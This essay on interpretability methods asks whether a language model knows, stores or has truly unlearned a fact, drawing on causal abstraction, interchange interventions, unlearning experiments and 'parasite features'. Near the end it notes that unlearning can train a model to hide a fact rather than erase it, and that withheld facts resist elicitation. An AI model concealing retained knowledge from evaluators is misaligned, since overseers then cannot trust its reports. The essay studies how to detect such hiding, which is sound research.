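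Nobody can simply read a language model's weights to see whether a fact is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses networks small enough to read this way. Each had two layers and learned to detect whether its inputs satisfied any of several rules, such as one requiring inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 to all be on. The pattern of weights in the first layer shows which rules the network has learned. The researchers then made the networks stop detecting one rule while still detecting the others.

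Two methods of "erasing" the rule stopped the network from detecting it but left the pattern of weights for the rule almost unchanged. The change was measured as a distance between the weights before and after, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one. After reversed training, the distance was 0.000 for the neurons that detect rules and 0.002 for those that suppress false alarms. The other method trains a copy of the network to be better at the rule, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Its distances were 0.004 and 0.017. The measure ignores the overall size of the weights, so it could miss a change that weakened the whole pattern evenly.

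The third method, distillation, gave distances of about 1. It trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples that do not involve the unwanted rule. The new network arranged its weights differently, and Kodama and colleagues found no sign of the original pattern. These networks learned logical rules rather than facts about the world, so the distances don't apply to language models. For the Oasis fact, the nearest equivalent would be to train a new model on text that never mentions the band's first gig. That model might still name the Boardwalk if it had learned enough about Manchester's clubs to infer the venue.

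## When a claim at one level supports a claim at another

When a model stops naming the Boardwalk, a researcher can conclude that its behaviour has changed. To conclude that the weights no longer store the fact, the researcher also has to assume something about how the weights produce that behaviour.

A few inferences from one level to another need no extra assumption. If a model retrieves a fact from its weights, the weights must, by definition, hold that fact. If a model reliably answers closed-book questions about Oasis's first gig, its weights must hold the answer or something from which it can work the answer out. Most other inferences can fail. One of these is the inference from a network's activations to the algorithm it is running, and the theory of causal abstraction sets out what that inference requires.

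### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network the variables are activations. In an algorithm they are a few meaningful quantities, such as which band a question is about. A map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this holds for every intervention the map covers:

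translation of (the network's state after an intervention) = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

The network and the algorithm therefore have to give the same answers even when someone makes a matching change to an intermediate step in each.

One example is a task given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a small network built by hand, one neuron computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The two neurons have equal values exactly when the inputs are equal. The map from the network to the algorithm's variable "the first pair matches" therefore only has to check whether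 these neurons have equal values.

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own group of neurons. Researchers found no such groups for the algorithm's variables in a network that had learned this task. They did find the variables after rotating the activations, which replaces the original neurons with new axes, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training it until interventions have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

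Researchers usually use an interchange intervention, a form of patching that gives a variable the value it would have had on another input. They then calculate the interchange accuracy, the share of these swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### A look-up with two variables

Suppose we think a model answers questions about bands with this algorithm, where *F* is a table of facts:

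answer = *F*(band, relation)

The table has four entries. Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk and comes from Manchester. The invented band from earlier, the Lanterns, played its first gig at the Haçienda and comes from Leeds. While the model processes a prompt about Oasis's first gig, we swap in activations from a prompt about the Lanterns' home city. The results below are also invented.

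| Activations swapped in | Predicted answer | Answer after a swap in an early layer | Answer after a swap in a later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band only | The Haçienda | The Haçienda | Leeds |
| Relation only | Manchester | Manchester | The Boardwalk |
| Band and relation | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds |
| **Interchange accuracy** | | **3/3** | **1/3** |

In the early layer, the algorithm and the map pass every test. In the later layer, the activations at the band's name already contain the relation, so swapping them also transfers "home city", and swapping the activations at the relation's words has no effect. Someone who tried only the last kind of swap would get a perfect score in both layers and miss the difference.

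The perfect score in the early layer is also limited evidence. In the first layer, swapping the activations for "Oasis" amounts to typing another band's name, so success shows only that the model can answer all the questions. The informative result is how far into the network the two variables stay separate.

In *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Wang and Xu (2025) ran swaps like these on Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, using 26 types of fact that the models could recall. They located the subject in layers 0 to 14 at the subject's tokens, the relation in layers 0 to 10 at the relation's tokens, and the answer in layers 15 to 31 at the last token. They concluded that the three work as separate parts of a function, with the subject as its input, the relation as its rule and the answer as its result.

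The separation can be brief. Guo and colleagues studied Dream, another diffusion model, in which tokens can attend in both directions. They removed what the first attention layer carries from the relation's words to the subject. Before the removal, the activations at the subject selected the right one of four relations 43 to 59% of the time. Afterwards the rate was 25 to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing random signals of the same size made no difference.

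Researchers can also test finer variables, such as a single attribute of a city. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to change one attribute without changing the others. If they moved only the continent from Tokyo to Paris, Llama-2 7B should have placed Paris in Asia but still answered that people there speak French. Their score averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so replacing everything about Paris would score only about half. Rotations trained to meet both requirements did best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) later compared methods on other tasks, and a trained rotation again worked best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn patterns without a specified target, were no better than plain neurons.

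We can't use causal abstraction alone to determine which of a model's answers are mistakes, because a table *F* that includes the model's errors fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call an answer a misrepresentation only if we prefer an algorithm that fits the network slightly less accurately, perhaps because it is simpler or because the wider system treats the answer as an error.

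### Maps that fit any algorithm

The main objection is that a sufficiently complicated map can make almost any algorithm fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no limits on the map, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof's assumptions are fairly weak, mainly that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can lead to every possible output.

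The proof assumes that a layer's activations still determine the whole prompt. A map can then work out the prompt from the activations, calculate any variable we like, and, after a swap, choose activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. One prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose a name. With complicated maps, this algorithm fitted Pythia language models almost perfectly, even when the models were untrained and their weights were random.

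One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This restriction is sensible because later layers can easily use information that a simple map can extract. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of such maps also roughly followed the model's progress in learning the task. They favour this reply on intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and some networks encode information in ways that simple maps miss.

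Simple maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model cannot use it. But a map can pick a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the model write "are" instead of "is". The model then seems to follow the absurd rule that women take plural verbs.

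The researchers found a map that produced this effect in Pythia-1B without adding a neuron. They also found a more plausible but misleading map in Llama 3.1 8B. The model correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91, which requires carrying a one, whereas adding 18 and 11 does not. When they swapped the supposed carry variable from the second sum into the first, the model tended to answer 81, as the school method predicts. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model adds without those dimensions, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

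The maps in these experiments were only slightly more flexible than rotations, and under stricter conditions the same problem can arise with rotations alone. The problem comes partly from the score. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that interchange accuracy is based only on the algorithm's output, not on its variables or causal structure.

The other reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map gives control over the network, but they say that not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should support predictions about new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs in the way the algorithm describes, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows instead of faces. Many contrived maps don't support such predictions. When Sutter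 and colleagues tested a map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, provide the best evidence that a good map helps predict a model's behavior. They took the activations that carried a relevant variable in a new prompt and inserted them into prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already answered correctly. If the output became the model's answer to the new prompt, they predicted that this answer was right, because the model had probably computed the variable in its usual way. On factual questions with unfamiliar worked examples, this method rated a right answer above a wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 86% for a probe on the last token and at most 74% for the model's own confidence.

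Requiring the map to work on new inputs is the stronger reply, but those inputs have to differ in kind from the ones used to train it. The carry variable passed its test on sums that were not used to train the map. For the look-up algorithm, a map trained on some bands should also work for other bands and for differently worded questions. Removing the activations the map picks out should damage the model's answers.

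Even a map that passes all these tests describes only activations while the model processes a prompt. The algorithm includes the table *F*, but the swaps don't show which weights store its entries.

### Six inferences

Each inference in the table is common, and each can be reasonable once someone has supplied the missing premise.

| Inference | Missing premise | Counterexample | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
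| It answers, so it knows | The answer depends on the fact and not on luck or a cue | A model names the Boardwalk for every Manchester band | Reword the question, ask about other bands and swap the band's activations |
| It fails, so it does not know | The model would have answered if it knew | A model fails only because the examples in the prompt changed | Try other prompts, and check that they bring out facts known to be stored |
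| It knows, so the fact is stored in some place | The model recalls the fact, and a separable set of weights holds it | A model works out the venue from several other facts | Move the candidate weights into a model that lacks the fact |
| It can be read from activations, so the model knows it | The model uses what the probe reads | The added neuron carries gender, but nothing reads it | Change the information, then remove it, and see whether answers change as predicted |
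| An edit here works, so it was stored here | The edit changed the original record and did not override it | A "carry" direction changes sums that the model can do without it | Remove the part and see whether the model loses this fact in particular |
| It no longer says it, so it is gone | No other prompt or small change to the weights would bring it back | Unlearning adds suppression and leaves the fact in place | Try to recover it, and compare with a model that never learned it |

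**Inferring that a model knows a fact because it answers correctly** is usually reasonable for an open question about an obscure venue, because few wrong methods would produce the right club. The inference is much weaker for a multiple-choice question. Swapping the band's activations can strengthen it. If replacing the activations for Oasis with those for the Lanterns makes the model answer "the Haçienda", the model was not just naming a famous Manchester club. The swap doesn't show whether the model looked up the venue or inferred it from other facts about the band. Whether that difference matters depends on the definition of knowledge, since Newell would count what a system can work out as part of what it knows.

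A model's wrong answer does not by itself show that it lacks the fact, because accuracy also depends on the prompt. Huang, Tao and colleagues lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 78% just by replacing the worked examples in the prompt. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that adding five worked examples significantly improved factual recall in every language tested.

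How reliably a failed answer shows that a fact is missing depends on the model. In the test that used Wikipedia passages, GPT-5 had encoded about 88% of the facts it did not know without thinking, and the smallest Gemma model had encoded about 14%. A failure by the small model is therefore fairly good evidence that the fact is missing, while GPT-5 has usually encoded the fact but failed to recall it.

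Nobody can try every prompt, but researchers can estimate what fraction of stored facts a set of prompts misses. They could fine-tune the model on invented facts and count how many the prompts bring out. Suppose the prompts bring out 95% of stored facts, and the chance that the model has stored the Oasis fact is 50% before testing. If every prompt fails, that chance falls to 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the Oasis fact is as easy to bring out as the invented ones, which would be a poor assumption if developers had trained the model to withhold it.

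**Knowing a fact does not imply storing it in one place.** A model may derive a correct answer from other facts, or from a record spread over many layers. Even knowing the exact algorithm would not show whether the fact is stored in one place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about variables in general: a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching intervention, and this agreement still does not show where the network represents a variable. A claim that a fact is stored in a particular place therefore needs its own evidence from the weights, such as the transplant of fine-tuned layers proposed earlier.

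**It can be read from activations, so the model knows it.** Intervening on activations is the standard way to show that a model uses information, but parasite features can pass that test. *Parasite Features* suggests that a linear probe could pass it too, if the probe's direction happens to steer an unrelated output. It therefore helps to remove the information as well as change it. If removal makes the model worse at questions that need the fact, without changing its other answers, the model was probably using it. Even then, most definitions of knowledge would require more, such as use of the same information in several tasks.

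Changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. ROME edits worked about equally well whether or not causal tracing had located the fact in the edited layer. The carry direction is a similar case in the activations.

Removing a part can mislead in the opposite way, because a backup may take over and hide the part's role. Editing and removal are much more informative together. If an edit works and removal destroys this fact but few others, the part probably holds the fact. If an edit works but removal has no effect, the part may only provide access to the fact, or it may hold one of several copies. To tell which, researchers would have to remove the likely backups too.

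**The model no longer gives the answer, so the fact is gone.** This inference is the riskiest of the six when the model has been trained to stop giving the answer, because that training rewards hiding the fact as much as erasing it. Trying to recover the fact is a better test than asking for it again. Researchers could fine-tune the model on other facts that went through the same unlearning and check whether the Oasis fact returns with them. They would need to fine-tune a model that never learned the Oasis fact in the same way, because it might also start naming the Boardwalk by inference. If both models then give the answer equally often, the test has detected no trace of the fact in the unlearned model.

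People often combine these inferences. A developer might edit the layer where a private detail seems to be stored, find that the model no longer outputs it, and conclude that the detail has been erased. That conclusion relies on the last two inferences, and the successful edit doesn't provide evidence for the missing premise in either one.

### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz propose replacing the question of whether a model understands with a grade that depends on its internal structure. They distinguish three tiers:

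- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that unites different ways of referring to the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model has learned connections between features that correspond to facts, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball.
- **Principled understanding:** the model has a circuit that captures the rule behind many facts and no longer depends on memorising them one by one.

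Evidence for a feature has to meet several standards. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge, which ruled out a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When they amplified the feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even when asked which item at McDonald's had the most calories.

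Evidence for the top tier comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network often becomes simpler at the same time, as we would expect if it had replaced the memorised examples with a general rule.

For the Oasis fact, a single feature that represents the band however a prompt describes it would belong to the first tier, and a link from that feature to the Boardwalk would belong to the second. The third tier doesn't apply, because no principle determines where a band plays its first gig. A model that reached its answer through a general rule about Manchester bands would be using a more sophisticated mechanism but would have a weaker claim to know this fact. The tiers are therefore more useful for comparing what a model has learned about whole subjects than for deciding whether it knows a single fact.

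A single grade can also mislead because models often use several mechanisms at once. Claude, for example, used both a shortcut and a two-step route from Dallas to Austin. Beckmann and Queloz think such parallel mechanisms are a sign that a model's understanding differs radically from a person's, and they want participants in the debate to develop concepts that fit these systems.

The opposing view is that behaviour alone determines whether claims about knowledge are true. Davies and Khakzar say that most research on deep learning makes a similar assumption, that studying behaviour is enough to understand what models can do and what risks they pose. There is a good case for this view. Teachers decide whether pupils know a fact without examining their brains, and Newell defined knowledge without mentioning how a system stores it. If two models would give the same answers in every situation,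 it is hard to see what practical difference it could make to say that only one of them knows where Oasis first played.

Block meant his machine to show that internal differences can matter even between systems that behave identically in every situation, though his argument is less convincing for knowledge than for intelligence. The stronger reply is that nobody observes a model in every possible situation. We see a small sample of its answers and want to know what it will do with a new prompt, after more training, or when someone is trying to extract a fact. A model that has memorised the answers to fifty questions about Oasis and a model that answers them all through one shared mechanism may both pass a test on those questions but respond differently to a fifty-first.

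People who think that knowledge is only a matter of behaviour can accept this, because it treats mechanisms as evidence about untested behaviour. They would disagree with Beckmann and Queloz only about what the evidence is for. Both sides should examine a model's internals when a claim covers many more situations than anyone can test, such as the claim that a model cannot help someone make a pathogen. To check whether a model knows the answer to a pub quiz question, it is enough to ask the question several times.
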